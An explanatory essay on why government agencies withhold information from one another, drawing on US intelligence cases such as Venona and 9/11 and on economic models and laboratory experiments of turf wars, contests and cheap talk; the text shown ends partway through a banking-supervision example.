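# Why Government Agencies Withhold Information from Each Other

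## What withholding between agencies is, and how to recognise its causes

Each government agency gathers information that some other agency could use. Legislatures and presidents often tell agencies to share this information, but agencies frequently withhold it anyway. The famous cases come from intelligence work, but offices with nothing secret to protect also withhold information.

A human resources specialist at a US federal agency once asked colleagues elsewhere in government for a list of the skills and abilities that a staff attorney should have. Agencies use such lists to assess candidates and plan training. A manager at another department saw no reason not to send her his department's list, but a second official there overruled him, saying it was for internal use only. The manager could describe how the department had drawn up the list but could not send it. Government Executive's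 *Collaboration-minded feds see barriers to working together* reports the case without naming either agency.

### The forms it takes

Withholding means refusing, delaying, narrowing or attaching conditions to another agency's access to information, or not disclosing that the information exists. The agency that has the information is the holder, and the agency that wants or needs it is the recipient. The term is neutral, because holders sometimes have good reasons to withhold. In *Share and Share Alike*, a study of why US intelligence agencies hoard information, the law professor Sales (2010) assumes that more sharing would be good but acknowledges that a shared report can expose a spy or a surveillance method.

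The specialist was refused the list but given partial access, in the form of an account of how to make one. Delay is harder to interpret. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, the economist Anthony Downs (1964) proposed as a law that requests for a free service rise until they exhaust the agency that supplies it. Since the agency cannot charge money, it imposes what Downs called "quasi-prices", such as long waits, lengthy forms and favours in return. An agency that answers other agencies' questions for free is in this position, so a three-month wait may be a disguised refusal or just a queue.

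An agency can also attach conditions to the information it shares. US intelligence agencies place some documents under originator control, so the recipient may not pass them on without the consent of the agency that supplied them. Sales imagines the Department of Homeland Security giving the State Department its threat assessments of travellers bound for the United States, in return for a promise not to distribute them further. The State Department would get what it needs, but no third agency would receive the assessments.

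Withholding is most complete when one agency never tells another that the information exists. In the 1940s US Army codebreakers on a project named Venona began to read Soviet messages about espionage in America. From 1948 the Army passed the results to the FBI, where most of them stayed in the director's vault. Nobody told the Central Intelligence Agency about Venona until 1952, as Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan recounted in his *Chairman's Foreword* to the 1997 report of a commission on government secrecy. An agency cannot ask for something it has never heard of, so any count of refused requests will miss this kind of withholding.

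### Failures to share that nobody chose

An agency can fail to share information even when it has no wish to withhold it. When the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, took up *Data Sharing between Public Bodies*, public bodies kept reporting that they could not share the data they needed to share. The Law Commission could not tell whether the law or practical and cultural barriers were responsible, so it set out to find the root causes before proposing any reform. SCL, a British society for technology law, quoted its list of possible causes other than the law itself: poor guidance, insufficient technology, cultural blocks, inadequate organisation and excessive sanctions.

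Incompatible systems are the most obvious of the three main innocent causes. If one agency files people by passport number and another by home address, matching their records takes money and staff, even when both agencies want to share. Investigators of the September 11 attacks found technical barriers of this general kind as well as policy barriers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information* (2011).

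Another cause is a real legal bar. Under the US Espionage Act, an official commits a crime by giving certain defence information to a person not entitled to receive it, who may well also work for the government. The best-known bar of recent decades was the "wall" inside the US Justice Department. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 allowed wiretaps under looser rules than those for ordinary criminal cases if the purpose was to obtain foreign intelligence. Courts and officials came to read this as requiring that foreign intelligence be the *primary* purpose. Based on its analysis of the surveillance statutes, the department then wrote guidelines that effectively stopped the FBI's intelligence officials from exchanging data with their law-enforcement counterparts.

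Sometimes the holder does not realise that the information matters to anyone else. Sociologists call one source of this "structural secrecy". As an organisation divides into specialised units, each unit finds it harder to understand what the others do. The political scientist Amy Zegart, in *Implementing Change*, applies the idea to the FBI in the summer of 2001. Within seven weeks, an agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending terrorists to American flight schools, agents in Minneapolis detained a suspicious flight student, and the New York office began searching for two men who later hijacked one of the planes. The FBI had 56 largely independent field offices, and none of the agents on these cases knew about the others. Structural secrecy does not explain everything, though, because the Phoenix agent did see that his warning concerned others, and his memo recommended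 notifying other intelligence agencies.

Zegart also borrows an example from the political scientists Bendor and Hammond, in which a warning is lost even though everyone follows the rules. Nine analysts each watch one kind of terrorist group in one region. Each reports 1 if activity is intensifying and 0 if not.

| Groups watched | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with al-Qaeda | 1 | 1 | 0 |
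| Affiliated with Iran | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unaffiliated | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Nine analysts are divided equally among three bureaus. A bureau chief alerts the director if at least two of the bureau's analysts are worried, and the director alerts the president if at least two chiefs are. If each bureau covers a region, only the chief for region A has two or more worried analysts, so the director hears from one bureau and the president hears nothing. If each bureau instead covers a type of group, the al-Qaeda and Iran chiefs each have two worried analysts, so both alert the director, who warns the president. The analysts' nine reports are the same in both cases. In the regional case, an inquiry that later found the unconnected reports might well wrongly suspect someone of withholding them.

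### A test

Two questions help to distinguish unwillingness from other causes of withholding: whether the agency still refuses to share once the technical and legal obstacles are gone, and who gains from the refusal.

The refusal to share the skills list is easy to classify as unwillingness. The manager was ready to send it, so there was no technical problem. The official who overruled him said the list was for internal use and, as far as the story goes, cited no law. The department also knew that someone wanted the list, because the specialist had asked for it. It is less clear who gained from the refusal. Government Executive blames refusals of this kind on agencies that are reluctant to share, bosses who want staff to stick to their own office's business, and distrust between officials. Any of the three could explain this one.

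The removal of the wall came close to testing whether legal barriers were what kept agencies from sharing information. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 was meant to remove the legal obstacle, and a specialised appeals court helped complete its removal the next year. Congress then directed federal agencies to exchange "homeland security information", and in 2004 the government set up an "information sharing environment" for national security data. In 2009 an inspector general for the intelligence agencies still found that a culture of protecting turf was a problem, and that officials who failed to collaborate faced few or no consequences. Sales concludes that reformers had repealed the legal impediments but had not changed the incentives.

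That inference is reasonable but weaker than it looks. The wall separated the FBI's intelligence officials from criminal investigators, whereas the complaints of 2009 concerned the intelligence agencies in general, so the refusal to share that persisted was not quite the same one the law had required. The law also remained partly unclear, since one of Sales's own proposals is to clarify which kinds of information officials may share. Sales calls the article's conclusions tentative because much of the evidence is classified. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Sales cites as a dissenter, doubted that the 9/11 Commission had identified any current impediment to sharing.

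Asking who gains is necessary because an agency can have both a legal reason and a self-interested reason to withhold information. On Sales's account, the wall suited the FBI's intelligence officials, since investigators who knew about a surveillance target might have pressed for an immediate prosecution. An official in that position can truthfully cite the law and still welcome it. Agencies sometimes seek the restriction themselves. The Department of Homeland Security apparently persuaded the president to exempt some of its data, including data on critical infrastructure, from new government-wide rules for sensitive but unclassified information. Sales suggests that the department may have been trying to keep rivals from using its material.

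Fear of the law should also be distinguished from the law itself. A UK government report on data sharing found that public bodies seemed to share less because they thought the penalties under the Data Protection Act were disproportionate. An official who wrongly believes that a disclosure is illegal, or who could lawfully make it but fears the penalty for a mistake, is held back by an incentive rather than a legal bar. Britain did have real legal obstacles, however. Powers to share data were scattered across a very large number of statutes, and in 2014 the Law Commission recommended a full project to map, simplify and clarify them, as Local Government Lawyer reported in *Law Commission urges full reform project on data sharing and public bodies*. In such cases, the test gives no clear answer until the law is clarified.

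### Why an order to share is not enough

Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ from its own. For example, a homeowner who hires a builder by the day is a principal, and the builder has a reason to work slowly. In government, the principal is the legislature, president or minister on whose behalf agencies act. The principal gets better advice when agencies pool what they know, but the agency that shares bears the burden, and most of the benefit goes elsewhere.

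Suppose that an hour of the holder's time would save the recipient a month. Anyone responsible for both agencies would want the hour spent, but the holder's managers answer only for their own agency, for which the hour is a loss. Sales describes the result as an externality, meaning a harm that falls on someone other than the person who decides. The hoarding agency keeps all the benefits, while its rivals go without the data and policymakers get worse assessments. Each agency can therefore act sensibly in its own interest and leave the government as a whole worse off. Laurence Tai's formal model in *Interagency Information Sharing with Resource Competition* adds a complication. The principal who benefits when two agencies inform each other also divides support between them, so each agency wants the other's information and also wants to look the more capable of the two.

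The hour of work cannot fully explain the withholding, however, because sending the skills list would have taken a minute. A department that refuses such a small task must fear something other than the work.

The principal also cannot simply order the agencies to share and check that they have done so, because only the agencies know what is in their files. In *Bureaucracy*, written early in the twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber put this imbalance at the centre of official power. He argued that the "political master", whether a parliament, a president or a monarch, faces trained officials as a "dilettante" faces an expert, and that officials widen the gap by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. Weber allowed that diplomacy and military administration need some secrecy, but thought that the bureaucracy's interest in power extended secrecy far beyond those fields: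 "The concept of the 'official secret' is the specific invention of bureaucracy". He noted that Prussia generally published only those official statistics that could not harm the bureaucracy's intentions.

Weber wrote mainly about secrecy towards rulers, parliaments and the public. He mentions rivalry between offices only briefly, as in tsarist Russia, where ministries fought one another like separate provinces and sent one another masses of memoranda that the tsar could not judge. He also described how rulers defended themselves by gathering experts into councils and using some to keep others in check. This was sensible, but it presumably gives each expert a reason to withhold information from the others.

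Downs made rivalry between offices central. In the 1964 paper, a summary of the theory he published in full as *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), each bureau tries to stake out, defend and expand a "territory" of policy. The boundaries are never settled, because each bureau's work keeps affecting the work of others. A bureau that cannot predict what its neighbours will do has good reason to want control over whatever affects its own work, so Downs did not attribute the resulting fights to petty jealousy. Some of his officials, the "conservers", care mainly for their own security and convenience, and the one who held back the skills list could have been one of these. Others, the "advocates", are loyal to their organisation, judge fairly between proposals inside it, and turn partisan only against outsiders, so even an agency full of honest advocates could withhold a great deal. James Q. Wilson, a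 political scientist on whom Sales draws, likewise held that agencies prefer "autonomy to competition".

Moynihan, whose commission began its hearings with Weber's writings, applied the argument to secrets between agencies. An organisation with a secret, he wrote, keeps it until it gets something in exchange, such as another secret or access to a meeting, and so the government becomes a market. The market works badly because trading is slow and difficult, and nobody knows what the things traded are really worth.

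Four incentives account for most of an agency's reluctance to share information. The first is turf, the tasks and decisions that an agency regards as its own. A rival that learns enough may take over an operation or win the attention of the officials to whom both agencies report. The second is fear of blame and legal liability. An official who shares something that later leaks can suffer for it, while keeping quiet is usually safe. An FBI supervisor warned in the 1990s that sharing could be a "career stopper". The third is the need to preserve confidentiality privileges. An agency that has promised secrecy to the people who supply its information may lose their cooperation if it passes the material on, and one whose papers the law shields from litigation may lose that protection. The fourth is doubt that the recipient will guard the information or use it properly. Moynihan thought that this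 was why the CIA was not told about Venona for years. The decoded cables showed that Soviet agents had thoroughly penetrated the CIA's wartime predecessor, and the Army and the FBI were apparently unwilling to trust the new agency with the secret. Moscow learned of the codebreaking from an American cipher clerk in 1948, and the CIA learned of it four years later.

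## Turf: protecting influence and autonomy

An agency that guards its turf may be protecting what Sales calls influence or autonomy. Influence is an agency's ability to shape the decisions of the officials it reports to, above all the president. Autonomy is its ability to pursue its own priorities without interference from rivals or superiors.

### Influence and the terms of a swap

Sales compares an intelligence agency to a firm. It collects raw material, such as intercepted emails and reports from spies, and turns it into assessments for the president and other senior officials. In return it gets prestige, attention and possibly a better budget. These rewards come over months or years and rarely for any one report, so an agency seldom knows what it gained from a given piece of information. It can tell much more easily whether the president is listening to it or to a rival.

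Agencies compete for limited space in the President's Daily Brief, a digest of intelligence that the president receives each morning. Analysts regard an entry in it as a crowning achievement, and each agency tries to crowd out the others' reports with its own. If the FBI gives the CIA the fact that completes a case, the CIA may write the entry and take the credit. Economists call this free riding, because the CIA benefits from work that the FBI did.

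Sales's second sign that agencies seek influence is that they sometimes tell officials what those officials already believe. Some observers think this happened with the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. The example fits the theory poorly, because Sales defines influence as getting policymakers to do something they would not otherwise have done, and an agency that confirms their existing plans has not done that. Sales concedes that this is a somewhat different kind of influence.

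If the president listens more to the CIA, he listens less to the FBI, so influence is a zero-sum contest, or nearly so. Sales derives a condition for sharing from this. Suppose the CIA and the FBI are considering swapping files. Let B be how much the FBI's file would improve the CIA's assessments, and C how much the CIA's file would improve the FBI's. A private firm in the CIA's position would agree whenever B was greater than zero, however much its partner gained. But if the CIA cares about its standing relative to the FBI, it agrees only if B is greater than C.

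Suppose that swapping information would improve the CIA's work by 3 points and the FBI's by 5. The president, who reads both agencies' work, would want the swap because it would add 8 points in total. But the CIA refuses because it would fall 2 points behind the FBI.

Taken literally, the condition is too strong. If both agencies knew B and C and cared only about their relative standing, they would never have reason to swap, because whatever put one ahead would put the other behind. Agencies do swap information, so they must care about something besides relative standing. In a milder and more believable version, the CIA might count each point the FBI gains as half a point lost. It would then weigh its own gain of 3 against a loss of 2.5 and agree to the swap. It would refuse only if it counted more than three-fifths of the FBI's gain as its own loss, so the outcome depends on how intense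 the rivalry is. Sales expects free riding to worry agencies most when they compete directly, as the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) do in collecting intercepted communications.

In practice the CIA knows neither B nor C. It has not seen the FBI's file, so it cannot judge what the file would add to its own work. Nor can it judge what its own file would do for the FBI, since that depends on what the FBI already has. Suppose that B is equally likely to be 1 or 7, and that C is equally likely to be 1 or 5, whatever B turns out to be. There are four equally likely results:

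| Gain to the CIA (B) | Gain to the FBI (C) | Change in the CIA's standing relative to the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | +6 |
| 7 | 5 | +2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | −4 |

The CIA gains 1 point on average from the swap, so it would agree if it were indifferent to risk. Suppose instead that it minds losing a point three times as much as it likes gaining one. The last row then counts as −12, the average falls to −1, and the CIA refuses. It would have agreed if it had known for certain that B and C equaled their averages, 4 and 3.

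In this example, uncertainty makes the CIA more likely to refuse only because it fears losses, a caution that Sales attributes to the career risks officials face. But uncertainty can also deter an agency that isn't unusually afraid of losses. The FBI knows what is in its own file, so if it is eager to swap, the CIA may suspect that the file contains little of value and that the FBI expects to come out ahead.

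### Autonomy and the fear of interference

An agency may also withhold information when no credit is at stake, because telling a rival about an operation gives the rival a chance to interfere. Sales imagines that an employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is spying for Russia. The CIA would want to use him as a double agent to feed Moscow false information, which requires secrecy. The FBI would want to prosecute him, which would expose him publicly and end his usefulness to the CIA. Whichever agency finds him first has a reason not to tell the other, even if the other promises to share the credit.

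An incident in 1942 shows the kind of interference agencies fear. On the night of 21 October, less than three weeks before the Allied landings in North Africa, operatives of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's wartime predecessor, broke into the Spanish embassy in Washington. They meant to copy a cipher tape from a safe so that the United States could better eavesdrop on Axis communications. The FBI had somehow found out, and its director, J. Edgar Hoover, sent agents to arrest the OSS team. The agents drove up with lights flashing and sirens blaring, which ended the operation. Sales takes the story from *Wedge*, Mark Riebling's history of the rivalry between the FBI and the CIA.

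The raid supports the claim that a rival who learns of an operation can ruin it, but it is weaker evidence that secrecy is the sensible response. The OSS apparently had not told the FBI, which found out anyway. An agreement beforehand might have kept the squad car away, but it might also have given Hoover time to object.

The two agencies' jurisdictions were also unsettled. President Franklin Roosevelt assigned responsibility for domestic counterintelligence in June 1939 but, according to FAS's *Counterintelligence In World War II*, did not clearly define who was accountable for such operations overseas. A year later he gave the FBI responsibility for foreign intelligence in the Western Hemisphere. A burglary of a foreign embassy in Washington could plausibly concern both the FBI and the OSS, and Sales expects the worst fights where jurisdictions meet like this.

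Hoover's fierce reaction to intruders at home does not necessarily mean that he wanted to take over intelligence work abroad. *New Insights Hoovers Role*, an article on the CIA's website based on the administrative files of the FBI's wartime foreign-intelligence service, argues that historians have exaggerated his interest in expanding overseas between 1940 and 1942.

### Why agencies turn down new territory

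The economist William Niskanen argued that government bureaus try to maximise their budgets. He later narrowed this to the discretionary budget, the money left after a bureau covers the minimum cost of its expected work. James Q. Wilson disagreed, writing that "Government agencies are more risk averse than imperialistic". He described a highly autonomous agency as having few rivals, few political constraints and a widely shared understanding of its central tasks. A new responsibility may bring money, but also more rivals, more constraints and less agreement about those tasks. A Law & Liberty discussion of Wilson's work likewise describes bureaucrats as drawn more to autonomy than to enlarging themselves or their agencies.

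In one of the best-known examples, the FBI resisted calls from Congress for years to take on narcotics investigations. Sales writes that it preferred its traditional work of solving kidnappings and feared that the drug problem would prove intractable and spoil its reputation for competence. Reason's *Getting Down to Details*, a review of Wilson's book *Bureaucracy*, also cites the FBI's reluctance to join the drug war. According to Kirkus Reviews, Wilson's earlier book *The Investigators* attributed the FBI's long preference for "gangster" cases over white-collar and syndicate crime to its managers' needs, including Hoover's wish to keep agents from temptation.

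The US Army Corps of Engineers similarly declined for many years to extend environmental protection to wetlands, although Congress had signalled fairly clearly that it wanted the Corps to do so. The Corps's traditional priority was the country's navigable waterways. It feared that wetlands would take resources from that work, and that its inexperience in environmental matters would harm its reputation for efficiency. Sales takes both this case and the narcotics case from *The Rest is Silence* (2009), an earlier article he wrote with the law professor Jonathan Adler. They argued that courts should not defer to an agency's view of its own jurisdiction, whether the agency is claiming power or disclaiming it.

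After the September 11 attacks, politicians pressed the FBI to remake itself as a counterterrorism agency. *How Security Agencies Control Change* (Roberts, 2009) finds that the bureau again resisted, declining to change as much as they wanted because it had its long-term responsibilities in mind. The number of its "intelligence" employees rose only from 1,013 in the 2001 fiscal year to 1,164 in early 2004. The CIA also resisted major reorganisation, but Roberts judges that its many administrative and analytical tasks kept it from developing the coherent outlook that real autonomy requires.

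If agencies want autonomy more than size, they will not easily trade information for staff or funds, as an agency that wanted to grow might. They would refuse if the bargain also brought interference. They should also be less protective of information about work they do not want. The FBI of those years, for example, would probably have passed drug leads to other agencies quite freely while holding on to its kidnapping cases. The narcotics and wetlands examples do not test this prediction, because they show only that agencies turned down tasks, not what happened to the information.

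### Three comparisons with business

Sales uses three kinds of commercial behaviour to explain why agencies withhold information. The first is keeping a trade secret. Kentucky Fried Chicken's recipe is valuable because competitors do not have it. Likewise, the FBI's information helps the FBI stand out only while the CIA lacks it. A firm can let a partner use its secret under a promise of confidentiality, and agencies do much the same through originator control.

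Sales compares an agency's information to a firm's trade secret. A firm that publishes its secret loses a legal right, while an agency that shares a file loses only its advantage over rivals, although Sales considers the economic effect the same. A more serious difference is that a firm can charge for its secret, whereas agencies have no good way to compensate one another. Sales considers giving the supplying agency a share of the recipient's budget, but this would not make up for its lost influence. Intelligence reports already credit other agencies in footnotes, yet agencies still hoard information, and joint authorship would mean little if ten agencies had contributed. Sales admits that the analogy is close to breaking down here. Lee Hamilton, vice-chairman of the 9/11 Commission, rejected the analogy's starting point, telling Congress that the information belonged to the entire government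 and the American people.

A firm may also refuse to deal with a competitor. Microsoft once threatened to cancel the Apple version of its Office software to strengthen its position in the market for web browsers. Sales sees something similar in the CIA's treatment of Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two al-Qaeda members who attended a meeting in Malaysia in January 2000. The CIA learned that Mihdhar had a US visa. An FBI agent assigned to the CIA asked permission to tell the bureau, and the CIA replied that it was not a matter for the FBI. Two months later the CIA learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, and again it told neither the FBI nor the State Department. Both men later helped hijack the plane that struck the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission reported that the FBI's director had heard about the meeting, but not about the visa or the flight.

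Sales speculates about several motives for the refusal. The FBI might have demanded to lead the investigation, or its involvement might have spoiled a chance to turn the two men into double agents. Either concern would be about autonomy. Publicity from a prosecution might also have angered the Saudi intelligence officials who had supplied information about the men, but that concern would be more about protecting a source than defending turf.

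The NSA's conduct fits the comparison better. FBI agents and prosecutors in New York who were investigating al-Qaeda's attacks wanted the NSA's recordings of Osama bin Laden's satellite telephone calls. The NSA shared them at first and then stopped, evidently to protect its sources and methods. It gave in after the investigators drew up a plan to capture the signal themselves with antennas in Palau and on Diego Garcia. A firm might do the same once a competitor was about to make its product. But a sincere worry about secrecy could also have led the NSA to give in, because refusing would have protected less once the FBI was going to have the calls anyway.

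Intelligence agencies also differ from competing firms in that the president is both their boss and almost their only customer. Sales acknowledges that they could be seen as divisions of a single company, like Pepsi and Frito-Lay within PepsiCo, but prefers to treat them as separate firms because the president uses their work as well as commanding them. However, a chief executive can order one division to help another, while a customer usually cannot order a firm to supply its competitors. If such an order fails, the explanation must include why the boss cannot enforce it, which a comparison with independent firms leaves out.

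Sales compares a 2006 report on sharing terrorism information with foreign governments to an agreement between competing firms to divide a market. The report, produced by a group of American agencies, allowed an agency to agree, if a foreign government required it, not to pass that government's information to other American agencies. The FBI, for instance, could take information from MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, and keep it from the Department of Homeland Security. Sales reads this as a pact in which each agency gave up its claim on the others' foreign material to protect its own. Wilson had observed that officials would rather have a monopoly on a small piece of turf than compete over a large one.

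Business cartels usually agree on prices, which agencies cannot do because the president and Congress decide what each receives. Such cartels also tend to collapse when a member secretly undercuts the rest. Sales expects agencies' arrangements to last longer because agencies have no prices to cut and soon notice when another agency moves into their territory. The 2006 report can be read more innocently, since foreign governments do impose such conditions and an agency that refused them all might receive nothing to share. The report did describe some restrictions as unacceptable, but Sales objects that it did so without specifying which, and so left the judgement to agencies with an interest in the answer.

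### How far the evidence goes

Sales repeatedly calls the evidence for influence and autonomy "anecdotal", and most of the anecdotes allow another explanation. They also do not quite fit the article's stated subject, strategic intelligence, which is information about what hostile powers can do and intend to do. Sales sets aside operational information, such as a plan to arrest a suspect, but the embassy burglary and the imaginary nuclear spy are both operational matters, and the hunt for the two hijackers largely is too. Sales suggests that agencies may have even stronger reasons to hoard operational information. If so, the best anecdotes about autonomy may exaggerate its importance for strategic intelligence.

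The same gap appears in a short article Sales wrote after a passenger, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to bring down an airliner on Christmas Day 2009. Sales argues that warning signs did not circulate in the preceding months, and blames the desire for influence and turf. But the article's only specific example is from after the attack, when the FBI apparently decided to seek criminal charges without first consulting the director of national intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Counterterrorism Center. Sales suggests that the FBI may have feared losing control of the investigation. The article does not identify any agency that withheld a particular clue before the attack.

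Autonomy can also be used to explain opposite choices. Sales saw the Food and Drug Administration's claim of power to regulate tobacco as a pursuit of autonomy because it served the agency's mission of protecting public health. Sales also attributed the Corps of Engineers' decision not to protect wetlands to autonomy. To test the idea, researchers would have to establish what an agency regards as its mission before looking at which tasks it accepts.

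The claim about rivalry is easier to test, because it implies that agencies withhold most from those that do similar work and compete for the same officials' attention. The case of the skills list for staff attorneys counts against it. The department that refused to send the list was not obviously competing with the agency that asked for it, and the list would hardly have changed either one's standing. Turf explains the case of the CIA and the FBI much better than it explains this refusal.

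An agency can also lose turf by withholding information. After September 11, Congress put a new director of national intelligence at the head of the intelligence agencies in place of the CIA, and the Defense Department and the FBI took over some of the CIA's territory. An agency that looked far enough ahead might share information to avoid such a punishment. Sales answers that the harm from a reorganisation is spread across everyone in the agency, whereas the penalty for a bad decision to share falls on the official who made it. This is plausible, but it means that withholding is explained partly by officials' fear of personal blame and not only by the agency's interest in its turf.

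British counterterrorism agencies reportedly fight over turf less than American ones. If so, a desire for influence and autonomy cannot fully explain these fights, since British officials presumably have it too. Part of the difference may lie in how the two countries divide the work. MI5 cannot arrest suspects and relies on the police to do so, whereas the FBI both gathers intelligence and makes arrests. An agency that needs another to finish a job has less reason to withhold information from it. But the wall inside the US Justice Department also separated people with different jobs, and they shared very little. The British agencies' better relations could also come from long experience of working together, in which case redrawing American jurisdictions would not reproduce them.

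## Models and experiments on sharing between rivals

The FBI and the CIA compete for the president's attention, but they also differ in legal powers, training and the secrets they protect, so their history cannot show how much of their withholding comes from rivalry. Economists and political scientists have tried to isolate the effect of rivalry by building models in which agencies have few other reasons to withhold, and by paying people to play similar games in a laboratory.

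### Sharing a case and competing for the credit

The US Drug Enforcement Administration once gave its regional offices "buy money" for investigations according to the arrests they had already made. A heroin ring might operate across six regions, and an office that passed on a lead could lose credit for an arrest and the money that followed. Offices therefore had a reason to keep leads and informants to themselves. They were also reluctant to lend their best agents to the joint task forces the agency set up for particular investigations. In *Turf Wars*, Herrera, Reuben and Ting (2016) take this case from James Q. Wilson and model the choice such an office faces.

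They find a similar problem at PepsiCo when it owned Pizza Hut, Taco Bell and KFC. The three chains competed with one another and reported separately to the chief executive, and their managers rarely talked for fear of giving away trade secrets. The chains gave up an estimated $100 million a year in savings by not coordinating purchasing and other functions. A common boss was evidently not enough to make them share, which makes Sales's comparison of agencies to competing firms more reasonable.

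The model has two agencies. One, the originator, starts with a project and can keep it, hand it over to the other agency, or share it. For example, a drug enforcement office could keep a project by telling nobody about a lead. Each agency that has the project then decides whether to work on it, and the cost of working is the same for both. An agency that works adds its productivity, a number between 0 and 1, to the total output.

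Each agency values the total output at *m* per unit, whoever produced it. It also competes for a prize, such as public credit or a promotion, which is worth β per unit of total output and which only one agency can win. An originator that keeps the project is certain of the prize. If it shares, its probability of winning is

(its own output − its partner's output + 1) / 2

so two equally productive agencies each have an even chance.

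Suppose the originator's productivity is 0.75 and its partner's is 0.95, and the prize makes up 95% of the total reward (β = 0.95 and *m* = 0.025). If both work, they produce 1.70, but the originator has only a 40% chance of the prize. Its expected reward is 0.025 × 1.70 + 0.95 × 1.70 × 0.40, or about 0.69. If it works alone, it produces 0.75 but is sure of the prize, so its reward is (0.025 + 0.95) × 0.75, or about 0.73. The work takes the same effort either way, so the originator keeps the project to itself, and output is less than half of what it could have been. Herrera and colleagues call this outcome a turf war. If the prize makes up only 80% of the total reward, sharing brings the originator 0.71 and keeping the project brings 0.68, so it shares.

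In this model a bigger prize sometimes encourages sharing, whereas in Sales's account of a swap rivalry can only discourage it. When the prize is small, agencies may not work at all, and an originator gains nothing by inviting an idle partner. When the prize is large and the partner is productive, the decision to share depends on how strong the originator is. A weak originator shares because it could achieve little alone, and a very strong one shares because joint work makes the prize larger and it would still have a good chance of winning. Originators in between keep the project to themselves. Herrera and colleagues conclude that a principal should shift rewards from shared output to the prize, but only up to the point where turf wars become possible.

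Other versions of the turf-war model change its assumptions. In one, the prize is a fixed amount, as when agency heads compete for a particular post. Turf wars then begin at lower levels of productivity, because an originator can secure a large prize with little output. In another, agencies give up nothing by making an effort, and the result depends on how well their abilities fit together. If agencies produce more together than they could separately, the abler originators share, and they do so more readily as the gain from combining grows. If their abilities overlap so much that they produce less together than separately, only weaker originators share. This roughly fits Sales's expectation that agencies doing similar work withhold most from each other.

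Herrera and colleagues tested the main model on 192 participants at Columbia University in 2013. Each participant played 60 rounds, each with a randomly chosen, anonymous partner, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge. The partner's productivity was always 0.95. The originator's was 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95, and the prize made up 15%, 50%, 80% or 95% of the total reward. The model predicted a turf war in only one of these twelve combinations, the one where the originator's productivity was 0.75 and the prize was 95% of the reward.

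Turf wars broke out there. Originators with a productivity of 0.75 kept the project at most 8% of the time at the three smaller prizes, but 84% at the largest. Originators with low or high productivity kept it at most 9% of the time, whatever the prize. In the turf-war rounds, pairs earned 31% of the most any pair could have earned, compared with 89% where the model predicted both would work together. They even did worse than pairs with a weaker originator did at every prize except the smallest.

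Participants departed from the model mostly where a mistake did them little harm. For example, some originators handed the project over entirely when they would have done slightly better by sharing it and letting the partner do the work.

The experiment is good evidence that people will exclude a useful partner when the rewards favour doing so. It is weaker evidence of how often the rewards favour exclusion, because the crucial result comes from one combination that each participant faced in only about five rounds. Participants also knew exactly how productive both sides were and what each choice would pay. A drug enforcement office with a promising lead would know neither, and might misjudge in either direction.

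### Revealing information before a contest

An agency in the turf-war model gains something from its rival's work. Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015), in *Information sharing in contests*, take that gain away. Two firms compete for a prize such as a government contract. Each first decides whether to commit itself to revealing how much winning is worth to it, then learns its own value, and finally chooses how much to spend on competing. The firm that spends more wins, and neither gets its money back. If each firm's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a firm's expected profit works out as follows:

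| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm shares** | 16.7 | 11.0 |
| **Firm withholds** | 22.7 | 16.7 |

When each side decides alone, the firm does better by withholding, whatever its rival does, so sharing is what game theorists call a strictly dominated choice. A rival that knows the firm cares little about winning can beat it by spending little, and one that knows the firm cares a great deal can save its money. Kovenock and colleagues prove that this result holds well beyond the numbers in the table.

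If the firms make a pact that each will share only if the other does, both expect 16.7, the same as if both withheld. They are therefore indifferent to such a pact. If the hidden information is instead about something that matters equally to both firms, such as the level of demand in a market, they never agree to share.

A clue about a terrorist plot resembles information about demand, because it matters to every agency on the case. The model therefore implies that agencies would reject even a reciprocal agreement to share clues if they cared only about their standing, as the model's firms care only about winning. This is best read as a limiting case, because the FBI and the CIA presumably both want to stop the plot, whoever gets the credit.

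### When a principal is watching

In both models, the prize goes to whoever performs better, and the result doesn't affect later decisions. In Tai's model, by contrast, a principal divides support between the two agencies and can change the division in the second period after seeing what each produced in the first. Cooperation is easier to achieve in the last period than before it.

Suppose the CIA gives the FBI a lead in the first of two years, and the FBI uses it to solve a case. A president who sees only the solved case will think better of the FBI and may move money to it in the second year. The CIA has less to fear from sharing in the second year, because the president will not divide support between the agencies again. This reverses the usual pattern in repeated games, where people cooperate early to build goodwill and stop as the end approaches.

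Few agencies reach a last period, because another budget follows each one, so Tai's harder case is the normal one. If the model is right, agencies should share more when a principal has already settled their support for several years, and when she can see which agency supplied a lead. However, the footnote credits in intelligence reports have not solved the problem.

In an earlier version of *Turf Wars*, Herrera and Ting assumed that only the agency itself knows how productive it is. The principal may then also learn something about the agency's abilities from its decision to share a project, which gives the agency another reason to think carefully before sharing.

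### Why messages lose detail

Kovenock and colleagues assume that firms that share information also prove it is true, but agencies often send each other assessments that the recipient cannot check. Game theorists call such messages "cheap talk" because they have no direct consequences for the sender and commit nobody to anything.

Holthausen and Rønde's *Cooperation in international banking supervision* applies the idea to supervisors in two countries who must decide whether to close a bank that operates in both. Each supervisor has some information that the other lacks. They want different things because each cares only about the welfare of its own country, not because they are competing for credit or money.

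In a simplified example, a bank's health is equally likely to be any score from 0 to 100. The host country's supervisor knows the score. The home country's supervisor does not, but must decide whether to close the bank. The home supervisor wants to close it if the score is below 50. The host country depends on the bank's loans, so its supervisor wants to close it only if the score is below 30. If the home supervisor believed whatever number it received, the host supervisor would report a score of 40 as 60 to keep the bank open. The home supervisor knows this, so it cannot trust the number.

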